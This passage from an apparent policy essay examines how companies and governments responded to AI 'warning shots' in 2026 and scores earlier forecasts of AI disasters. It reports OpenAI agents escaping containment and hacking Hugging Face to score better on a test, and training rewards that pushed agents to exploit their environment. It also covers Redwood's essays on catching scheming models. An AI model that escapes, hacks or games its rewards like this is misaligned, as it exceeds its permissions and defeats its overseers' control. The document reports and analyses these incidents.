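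This pause was a response to the September escape, but the July incident probably influenced it too, because OpenAI stopped more of its work than it had after earlier escapes, even though it called this one less serious. If OpenAI had not just attacked Hugging Face, it might have patched the filter and carried on, as it did after the July 4 outage.

OpenAI has since allowed more outside scrutiny. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. These are still level 2 changes, which OpenAI can reverse. The company has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and its *Democratic governance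 of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident as a reason for them.

### A letter and a proposed limit

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *Beijing Business Today* reports that it nevertheless moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions, and announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. All of these changes followed misbehaviour by its own models, which it had looked for because of OpenAI's admission.

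On July 28, a week after the admission, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

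The statement asks for the means to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Signatories also disagreed about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement is about AI that automates AI research, so it only partly addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred.

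On September 4, the state legislators who led the writing of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a joint limit on their pace of development, with independent checks. They wrote that the recent behaviour of AI models "should serve as a warning shot to us all", according to the California State Senate. The companies had no such agreement by early December, but they had begun to discuss which measures one might use.

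On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, and that shared rules would reduce this competitive pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be.

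OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

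Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be awkward, because OpenAI's investigation had found that rewards in training sometimes encouraged its agents to exploit their environment. The exchange is level 1 so far, since neither company has committed to a limit.

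### Did several companies change course at once?

The alignment researcher Leo Gao had posted the question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. He counted as a warning shot a single event that directly caused several major AI organisations to turn sharply towards alignment. Bettors put the chance at 16% in April 2025 and 18% that December.

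The deadline passed three months after OpenAI's admission, and the evidence points towards "no". There is a good case that OpenAI changed direction sharply, but a "yes" requires at least two of six listed organisations to have done so: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese institute BAAI. Anthropic isn't on the list, so its changes don't count. Google and Meta signed the September accord and many of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but neither action shows that the companies moved substantially more effort to alignment. The question also excludes gradual changes caused by a series of smaller events, which fairly describes how the accord came about.

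The wording could matter in a closer case. One passage requires "at least two" of the listed organisations and another "more than 2" labs, so exactly two would satisfy only the first. DeepMind is part of Google but has its own place on the list, so one company's decision might count twice. Under the text, Gao decides ambiguous cases.

A common way to score such a forecast is the squared error, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

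If yes: (1 − 0.18)² ≈ 0.67

If no: (0 − 0.18)² ≈ 0.03

A "no" would therefore make the December forecast look good, but one question is weak evidence of whether the bettors understood AI companies. In Gao's question, an event counts as a warning shot only if companies react to it. Like the two-part forecasts described earlier, the 18% doesn't show whether the bettors doubted that an incident would happen or that companies would react.

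### What developers do when a model tries to escape

Two essays from Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, consider how a single developer might react. *Catching AIs red-handed* (2024) considers it plausible that companies would adopt a simple policy of no longer using a model once they had caught it trying to escape, though it acknowledges that this might seem "an absurdly weak" thing to ask of them. A later essay, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, discusses the possibility that a developer would carry on even when this was unjustified. It adds that such a developer might at least drastically increase the share of its resources devoted to the risk.

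OpenAI's behaviour fits the second possibility better. After the July 4 outage, it fixed the problem and continued training the models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused for weeks, spent much more on monitoring and then went back to building more capable models. The 20% figure for monitoring applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, so it doesn't show what share of the company's total resources now goes to safety. The company came closer to the stricter policy in September, when, according to *Beijing Business Today*, it decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new run with more alignment training.

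These cases are an imperfect test of Redwood's second essay, which is about "schemers", AIs that try to undermine their developers' safety measures. OpenAI's agents broke out in July to score better on a test, and a developer can more easily describe that as a fault to correct. A model that wanted to escape for good might frighten a company into shutting it down. But by then the model would be more valuable and harder to replace, and its developer would already have two precedents for pausing and then carrying on.

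## Predicted disasters that have not happened

The Hugging Face intrusion and the other escapes of 2026 injured nobody. People who worry about AI have also predicted events that would kill many people or cripple an economy. By December 2026, four of the most prominent had not happened: a pandemic made with AI's help, an AI-driven attack that cuts off power or water, a financial crisis caused by AI, and a mass-casualty accident with autonomous weapons. Most of these forecasts are still open, so it is too early to call them wrong.

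### A pandemic made with AI's help

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon supply the knowledge most people lacked to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He saw a substantial risk of this within two to three years, or by July 2026 at the latest.

Amodei forecast that AI would become able to help with an attack, not that an attack would happen, and he may have been about right. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with a basic technical education meaningful help with such an attack. This was a precaution and didn't prove that the model was dangerous. The assessment also came from the company Amodei runs as chief executive. No pandemic followed, and no public evidence links any outbreak to AI.

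In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but according to the study, an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

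By the experts' reasoning, the risk had by then been five times higher for about twenty months, but the absence of such an epidemic is almost no evidence against them. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%, so one such year favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.012. It would take about 57 such years in a row to favour it by two to one.

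### An attack that cuts off power or water

Gary Marcus, who correctly predicted a chatbot-related death in 2023, wrote in *Politico* in January 2025 that the year could easily bring the largest cyberattack in history, one that would take down a sizeable piece of the world's infrastructure, at least briefly. He gave generative AI's usefulness to criminals as one reason.

The infrastructure cyberattack that Marcus said "could easily" happen in 2025 did not occur. The year's most dramatic infrastructure failure was the April blackout in Spain and Portugal, and the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack. Marcus didn't say the attack would happen, but anyone who credits him with the 2023 prediction should also count this miss.

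The water attacks of July 2026 came closer to the predicted disasters. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that a pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. The town used stored water and asked residents to conserve, and workers restored the flow by hand within a couple of hours. Another Minnesota town, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency, and Clayton County, near Atlanta, told residents to boil their water.

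The hackers had targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted over 100 nationwide, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, but CPO Magazine's *CISA* reports no risk of contamination.

Investigators have not publicly established that the attackers used AI. McLaughlin's account of the attacks doesn't mention AI, and it describes targets easy enough to hack without an AI agent, such as equipment that was open to the internet and still had its factory password.

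Later official statements did not settle the question. In August, five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write working attack programs for one make of industrial controller, SC Media reports. The agencies wrote that this "dramatically reduces the technical expertise and time required", but they did not tie it to the July attacks. In September, Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, was asked about the bureau's approach after the water attacks and also said that criminals' use of AI was growing. The FBI then clarified that he had not been referring directly to the water attacks, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026).

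It isn't certain who the attackers were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. McLaughlin wrote in mid-August that no Iranian group had claimed the attacks, but CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says that one group, CyberAv3ngers, did. The claim may have come later, and it would prove little because Iranian actors sometimes exaggerate what they have done, according to CSIS.

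The clearest use of AI against a water supply came six months earlier, in January 2026. During the Mexican government breaches, the attacker used tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to help break into a local water utility's office network, then tried to reach the systems that control its machinery. The security company Dragos found that this attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

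Hackers also reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* traces almost everything known about the case to one newspaper report and mentions no role for AI. The British government said there was no threat to the wider electricity system, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

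The prediction requires an attack that both uses AI and interrupts service, and none has been confirmed. Hackers have used AI against a water utility, but they did not stop the water. Other attacks have interrupted water and power, with no confirmed use of AI.

Even proof that AI had helped carry out the Minnesota attacks might not lead to rules for AI. The American Water Works Association responded to the attacks by asking Congress for more cybersecurity funding. One defence-funded project is training AI agents to protect water systems. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, told McLaughlin that modernising infrastructure would take leadership from senior officials, and that "I don't think another attack is going to get us there."

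### A financial crisis caused by AI

In August 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, predicted that AI would be at the centre of future financial crises (Morris and Daniel, 2023). That October he told the *Financial Times* that an AI-triggered crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable" unless the government intervened (The Washington Times, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) gives his timing as the late 2020s or early 2030s.

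Gensler feared that too many banks and funds would rely on the same AI model or data supplier. One error could then lead them all to buy or sell at once. He suggested the trouble might start in the mortgage market or in part of the stock market.

This forecast was about a shared AI model giving investors the same bad advice, so a crash in the shares of AI companies would not confirm it by itself. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Those shares fell because investors had changed their minds about what AI companies were worth. An event closer to the forecast happened in May 2023, five months before Gensler set his deadline, when a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, pushed US share prices down slightly for a few minutes.

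Gensler's forecast runs until October 2033 and still applies, because the government has not intervened in the way he wanted. The SEC withdrew his proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology in June 2025, after he had left. He was trying to build support for that rule in 2023, so he had a reason to make the danger sound close.

It is possible to estimate how much the lack of a crisis should count against him. Suppose "nearly unavoidable" means 90%, and the risk is the same in every month of the decade. The chance of reaching December 2026, 38 months in, without a crisis would then be:

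0.1^(38/120) ≈ 0.48

Even someone who fully agreed with Gensler should have expected about a 50% chance of no crisis by now. The actual figure is higher, because he expected trouble mainly from the late 2020s.

### An accident with autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned in a February 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security that such weapons could cause a large accident. A person usually makes a mistake in battle only once, but a fault in an autonomous weapon can be present in every copy, so a whole fleet might attack the wrong targets before anyone could stop it. Scharre gave no date or probability.

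His concern came partly from real accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. These failures were serious but did not cause mass casualties, and they happened thirteen years before the forecast.

Two later cases partly resemble the prediction. A panel of United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say whether the drones had killed anyone while operating that way. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about twenty seconds checking a target. The Israeli army disputed the account. Strikes on these targets reportedly killed many people,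 but humans ordered them deliberately, so they were neither accidents nor attacks by an autonomous weapon.

No publicly known failure of an autonomous weapon since 2016 has caused mass casualties, but armies have strong reasons to keep such failures secret. The opportunities for such an accident are growing. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines, although people can operate such machines remotely.

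### Questions with a number and a date

Forecasting questions can avoid some of this vagueness by stating how many deaths or how much damage would count. One question on the forecasting platform Metaculus is whether AI would be the cause if a catastrophe before 2100 reduced the world's population by at least 10% within five years. This is precise, but it is little use for checking predictions of warning shots, because 10% of humanity is about 800 million people and the question may stay open for decades.

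The Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptics about AI incidents causing at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage by 2030. This question is more useful because of its 2030 deadline. No known AI incident had met either threshold by December 2026. It would be better to ask about deaths and damage separately, because the damage threshold is much easier to reach.

Leo Gao's question on Manifold has already passed its deadline, but it set no minimum for deaths or damage.

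### Why a missing disaster is hard to score

Scharre's forecast has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. The same is true of forecasts that AI will eventually cause a pandemic or that a deepfake will eventually decide an election. Marcus took more of a risk by naming a year. A forecaster who doesn't want to name a year can give a yearly probability instead, as the biosecurity experts did, though testing that probability takes decades if the disaster is rare.

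A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. The experts in the 2025 biosecurity study thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. AI companies have since adopted some safeguards. If no pandemic comes, we won't be able to tell from that alone whether Amodei exaggerated or his warning helped.

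Comparing places that took a precaution with places that didn't can sometimes show whether it works. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept internet-connected technology out of his system. The July hackers went after equipment exposed to the internet, which is decent evidence that his precaution works. Nobody can make the same comparison for a pandemic, because an outbreak that starts in a country with weak safeguards will also reach countries with strong ones.

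The hardest problem is that AI could contribute to a disaster without anyone being able to show it. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but despite extensive investigation, experts still disagree about where the virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, with low confidence. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it had requested.

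To attribute a pandemic to AI, investigators would have to establish its origin, find the people responsible, learn whether they had used AI, and judge whether they could have made the pathogen without it. An AI company's records might settle the last two questions, but the company may not have kept them, and it would have good reason to fear what was in them. If the people responsible had run an open-weight model on their own computers, there would be no company records.

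Cyberattacks are usually easier to trace. Anthropic found the Chinese espionage campaign in its own records, and investigators in Mexico could show that the attacker had used AI because the models involved were commercial. But months after the Minnesota attacks, nobody has publicly established whether AI was used in them. Anyone forecasting an AI-caused disaster should therefore specify what evidence of AI's role would be enough and who will judge it. Otherwise people could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true after the disaster happened.

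## Why some incidents led to action and others did not

The table lists seventeen predictions of events specific enough to check. Delays run from the day the public learned of the event. The response level is the highest that the event helped bring about by early December 2026, excluding responses only weakly linked to it.

| Who predicted it, and when | Predicted event | Did it happen? | First response | Highest level | What the response covered |
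|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings, 2016; Shariff and colleagues, 2017 | A self-driving car kills someone | Yes: a Tesla driver in 2016, a pedestrian in 2018 | 1 day (2018 case) | 3 | Narrower: one company in one state |
| A reader answering Kokotajlo, 2020 | AI assistants threaten users | Yes, February 2023 | Days | 2 | Narrower: long chats with one chatbot |
| Marcus, 2022 | A chatbot-related death in 2023 | Yes, March 2023 | Days | 2 (4 after later deaths) | Narrower: one app |
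| Amodei, 2023 | AI can help with a large biological attack by mid-2026 | Arguably, May 2025 | Same day | 2 | The predicted danger |
| University of Virginia experts, 2023 | Political operatives use a deepfake just before a vote | In part, January 2024 | 1 day (a state inquiry) | 3 | Narrower: robocalls |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The danger outpaces governments by about April 2026 | Arguably, April 2026 (Mythos) | Same day | 3 | Narrower: hacking |
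| Anthropic, November 2025 | Less skilled hackers run large AI-driven attacks | Yes, disclosed February 2026 (Mexico) | Unclear | 2 | Narrower: the accounts involved |
| *AI 2027* and Herd, 2025 | An AI can escape and hack, or hacks to finish a task | Yes, July 2026 (Hugging Face) | Immediate | 2 | The predicted danger, by voluntary means |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Rival models match Mythos and severe damage follows | In part, June 2026 | Weeks | 2 | Narrower: one OpenAI release |
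| Scharre, 2016 | A mass-casualty accident with autonomous weapons | Not publicly known | – | – | – |
| Researchers' bet, 2018 | A fake of a candidate passes two million views that year | No | – | – | – |
| Schiff, 2019, and others | A deepfake disrupts a US national election | Not shown | – | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 (5%) | A failed AI takeover changes the minds of half the sceptics | No | – | – | – |
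| Gensler, 2023 | An AI-triggered financial crisis by 2033 | Not yet | – | – | – |
| Marcus, January 2025 | A record cyberattack takes down infrastructure in 2025 | No | – | – | – |
| Biosecurity experts, 2025 (up to 1.5% a year) | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | No | – | – | – |
| Manifold bettors, 2025 (18%) | One event turns several AI organisations towards alignment | Almost certainly not | – | – | – |

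Nine of the seventeen events happened, though four of them count only on a generous reading of the forecast. Forecasters had given three of the other eight low probabilities, so it is to their credit that those three did not happen. Some well-known forecasts are not included because they named no checkable event, such as Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm and the prediction of a "Three Mile Island for AI".

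All nine events drew a response, at least seven of them within days. Six reached level 2 and three reached level 3, and none led to a statute by itself. In seven cases the response covered less than the predicted danger. That partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a disaster caused by a weak AI probably won't lead to measures against superintelligence. The support is weak because a company's first response to almost any accident is to fix its own product.

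These cases are few and hand-picked, and an incident that nobody reacted to is much less likely to be on such a list. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The database's editors had tagged reports as responses for only 48 of these cases, and only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements volunteered by the responsible company. The editors began tagging in 2023 and surely missed some responses. Even so, a typical AI incident gets much less attention than the nine in the table.

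### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A framework posted on LessWrong in 2026 sets out what an event needs in order to bring about an effective response. "Effective" here means a response that restrains the development of superintelligence, so even a strict law on chatbots would not qualify. There are eight conditions:

1. **Likely.** The event has a realistic chance of happening.
2. **Timely.** It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger.
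3. **Visceral.** People feel its effects. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 did more technical damage but made less of an impression outside the security world.
4. **Sudden.** It happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
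5. **Unexpected.** It shows observers something they had considered implausible.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. **Producing backlash.** It makes people want less AI development. A pandemic might do the opposite, by creating demand for AI that can design vaccines.
8. **Met by a ready response.** A well-formed policy already exists and has well-placed supporters.

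Three cases with very different outcomes show how well these conditions work. All three happened early enough to act on, so only the last six conditions can distinguish them. The grades are rough, and reasonable people would change some of them.

| Condition | Death of Sewell Setzer | Mexican breaches | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly | Partly | Yes |
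| Attributed to AI | Yes, though the company disputed it | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | Yes, against companion chatbots | Little | Little |
| Ready response | No | Partly | Yes |
| Highest level | 4 | 2, from companies only | 3 |

The framework correctly predicts the outcome of the Mexican case. The thefts did not interrupt any service that people depend on, and they came soon after a similar espionage campaign.

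The framework is worse at explaining the response to Mythos, which had hurt nobody and gave the public nothing to see. Officials also wanted defenders to have the model, which is close to the opposite of a backlash. Yet the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the banks on the day of the announcement, and within ten weeks the government had forced Mythos's successor offline. The framework is mostly about what moves the public, but here a few dozen frightened officials were enough to bring about action. A defender of the framework could correctly reply that no lasting restraint on AI development followed.

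Setzer's case doesn't meet the last condition, because no bill was ready when his mother sued. A California senator introduced one three months later. The framework also can't explain why this death led to a statute when the Belgian death of 2023 did not, because the two would get nearly the same grades. The obvious differences are that Setzer was an American child and that his mother sued and campaigned, but none of the eight conditions covers them.

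A further problem is that the framework treats all the conditions as necessary. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of meeting each one, and the chances are independent. The chance of meeting all eight is then:

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

The real conditions aren't independent, since a visceral event is also more likely to cause a backlash. But any list of eight requirements will make success look improbable, and after a failure it is easy to find one the event didn't meet. The length of the list accounts for some of the pessimism in the framework's conclusion that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response.

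### Who says that it matters

In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Matthew Mittelsteadt suspects that policymakers took the Hugging Face intrusion seriously partly because it made a good story and partly because AI companies, which have authority, stressed that it mattered. He thinks policy experts, himself included, rely too much on graphs of rising capabilities, which mean little to officials who know hardly anything about computers.

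Mittelsteadt cites comparable events that nobody presented well, including Mythos's escape, JadePuffer and the Mexican thefts. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had, on its own initiative, identified a Mexican water utility's control systems as a valuable target, which the attackers had not set out to reach. Mittelsteadt concludes that warning shots are "engineered, human creations" and that people should build systems to bring important incidents to officials' attention.

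The espionage campaign of 2025 is a problem for this account. Anthropic published a dedicated report on it, and the company's authority helped put the story on front pages, but the government's only response was a single hearing. Setzer's mother and the parents of the schoolgirls in the deepfake cases had no special authority on AI, yet laws followed.

The effect of presentation is also hard to separate from the effect of seriousness, because companies have more reason to publicise incidents they consider serious. Mittelsteadt partly accepts this, noting that OpenAI's model exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which made its attack more serious than the three that Anthropic disclosed afterwards.

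A broader version of his idea fits the autumn of 2026 better. The Senate negotiations that LaCasse describes began mainly because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had no official power to declare an emergency, but people tend to believe an insider who quits over a danger more readily than a company whose warnings also advertise its product.

### Officials who could already act

The fastest binding responses came from officials who needed no new law. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the incident there, the Federal Communications Commission ruled on cloned voices after 18 days, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after 22. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok about two weeks after the scandal began. New laws took longer. SB 243 came almost a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and the Take It Down Act came 19 months after the school deepfakes.

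Some of these orders clearly had an effect. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), California's records show that Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero after the suspension, as expected when a company takes its cars off the road. In the AI Incident Database, however, reported risk appears to rise after the suspension because news coverage jumped. The study compared reported risk in the six months before and after 17 events involving self-driving cars, including crashes, regulations and company decisions. None of the 17 was followed by a statistically significant change. The amount of news coverage is therefore a poor measure of whether a response worked.

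Having legal power to act doesn't mean a regulator will use it. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over the most capable models in August 2026, and by early December it was still assessing the answers to its questions about the summer's intrusions. Arizona, California and the US Commerce Department each had a more specific power. They could stop a particular company from doing something by withdrawing or refusing permission. OpenAI hadn't needed anyone's permission to run its hacking test, so no government could have stopped the test that way.

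California's law on serious AI incidents didn't help either. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold.

This explanation accounts well for the level 3 responses, including why they were narrow, since a permit covers one company and a robocall rule covers only robocalls. It does not explain where statutes come from.

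### Victims who organised

Laws have followed most reliably when victims or their families campaigned for them. Richards and colleagues studied the New Jersey school case in detail. Police had recovered none of the fake nude images, which made it hard to identify who was responsible. But one parent wrote to the others asking them to demand a better response. The parents then held meetings and pressed the school to teach students about misusing AI. The school, the police, the local council and legislators all became involved, and the database has 21 tagged responses for this incident.

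The database suggests that an incident can lead to action even when victims have no company to blame. Cases in which nobody knows who built or used the AI, most of them deepfakes, make up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people may have mobilised because they had nowhere to turn. Incidents in which large technology companies were plainly responsible often drew little or no formal response.

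Harm to institutions also seems to get a stronger response than harm to individuals. Microsoft launched an official investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in 2016. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The families' influence on chatbot law has continued to grow. On September 10, 2026, less than a year after signing SB 243, Governor Newsom signed a package of laws covering social media and AI chatbots. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) calls the package sweeping.

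The lack of victims campaigning for regulation may also help to explain why the Hugging Face intrusion has led to no statute. Setzer's mother asked legislators for rules, but the main victim of the intrusion was a company, and Kahn and Forlini report that Hugging Face did not ask for more regulation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued for open models without restrictions, because commercial safeguards had hindered the company's defence.

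Mythos is the clear exception to this explanation. It had no victims, organised or otherwise, and still drew a level 3 response.

### Proposals that were ready

In Kingdon's model, an event leads to action only if there is a proposal to attach to it. In September 2026, for example, Newsom responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents with an order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The politics had changed much more than the proposal. The order is addressed to state agencies, so it is weaker than the vetoed bill would have been.

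The White House also had an existing proposal to draw on. Kahn and Forlini cite a Bloomberg report, published the week before OpenAI's admission, that officials were reviewing a plan for an industry body to set standards for advanced AI. The plan was modelled on the organisation through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. The accord that six companies signed in September, which includes voluntary controls and outside audits, takes a similar approach.

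But having a bill ready is far from enough. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee in the House of Representatives by September 17 had reached the floor. The DEFIANCE Act was ready for both the Taylor Swift and Grok scandals, and the Senate passed it both times, but it still isn't law. A lack of ready proposals is therefore not the main reason Congress hasn't acted.

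SB 243 shows that a ready draft isn't strictly necessary either, provided somebody is willing to write one quickly and keep pushing for it. Incidents can also lead to better proposals. Hashim and colleagues write that within a few months politicians went from saying vaguely that something had to be done about AI to proposing detailed bills. Congress will therefore have better drafts for the next incident than it had in July, even if it passes none of them before then.

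A bill that was ready before an incident can also seem, wrongly, to have passed because of it. For example, Newsom signed two auditing laws on September 9, in the middle of the alarm about escaped agents. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, and this support may have helped them more than its agents' behaviour did.

### One alarm after another

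Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face intrusion mattered because of earlier events, especially Mythos. He said such events together gave regulators "enough data points" to see that AI could plausibly cause serious harm.

This view conflicts with the LessWrong framework, in which a slow series of incidents accustoms people to danger. There are examples of both. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the espionage campaign led to a congressional hearing, the Mexican thefts drew a few brief statements, and no government responded to JadePuffer. If the effects of incidents simply added up, JadePuffer should have had the largest effect because it came third.

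By contrast, OpenAI carried on after the July 4 outage but paused work after each of the next two incidents, and the second pause was broader.

The most likely difference is who noticed the incidents. The same people at OpenAI dealt with all three of its incidents, and the same American regulators heard about both Mythos and Hugging Face. Those regulators hardly noticed the Mexican thefts and JadePuffer, so these incidents added little to the effect of the others. If so, incidents have a cumulative effect only on people who notice them, and Mittelsteadt's point about presentation helps explain when people do.

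Medical research in the United States followed a similar course, according to AI Impacts. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Hearings and lawsuits followed, and more research hospitals set up review committees. The Willowbrook hepatitis study was exposed in 1971, and a year later people learned that researchers had left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men in Alabama for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, ten years after the first scandal. AI leaves much less time to respond, since by METR's measure the length of software tasks it can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months.

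### Laws that needed no accident

Some of the most important AI rules did not follow an accident. ChatGPT hurt nobody when it was released in November 2022, but it reached about 100 million users within two months and forced politicians to take a position on AI. European legislators changed their draft AI Act to cover models like it, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. The first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023, produced only a non-binding declaration.

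China moved faster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2023 the country began requiring companies to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the binding rules mostly cover content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped.

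California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Legislators passed both laws before any AI system had caused a catastrophe or anything close to one.

Lawmakers had to defend these laws without public anger to back them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The bill's drafters also had to anticipate the accidents it would cover. They planned for dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but the first serious escape caused neither.

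Laws passed after an incident tend to fit that incident closely and can miss the next one. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images posted without consent addresses Elliston Berry's complaint about Snapchat. The Act did little about Grok a few months later because it doesn't regulate the tools that make such images.

The AI statutes that can be traced to an incident with any confidence all concern harm to identifiable people, mainly children. The statutes on advanced AI itself were passed without an incident to prompt them. This seriously weakens the claim that only a disaster can produce rules for advanced AI, but it does not show that rules made without a disaster will be strong enough.

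### Thalidomide and Three Mile Island

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used existing safety rules to withhold approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices since 1959, and his drug bill was in trouble when the story broke in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it that October.

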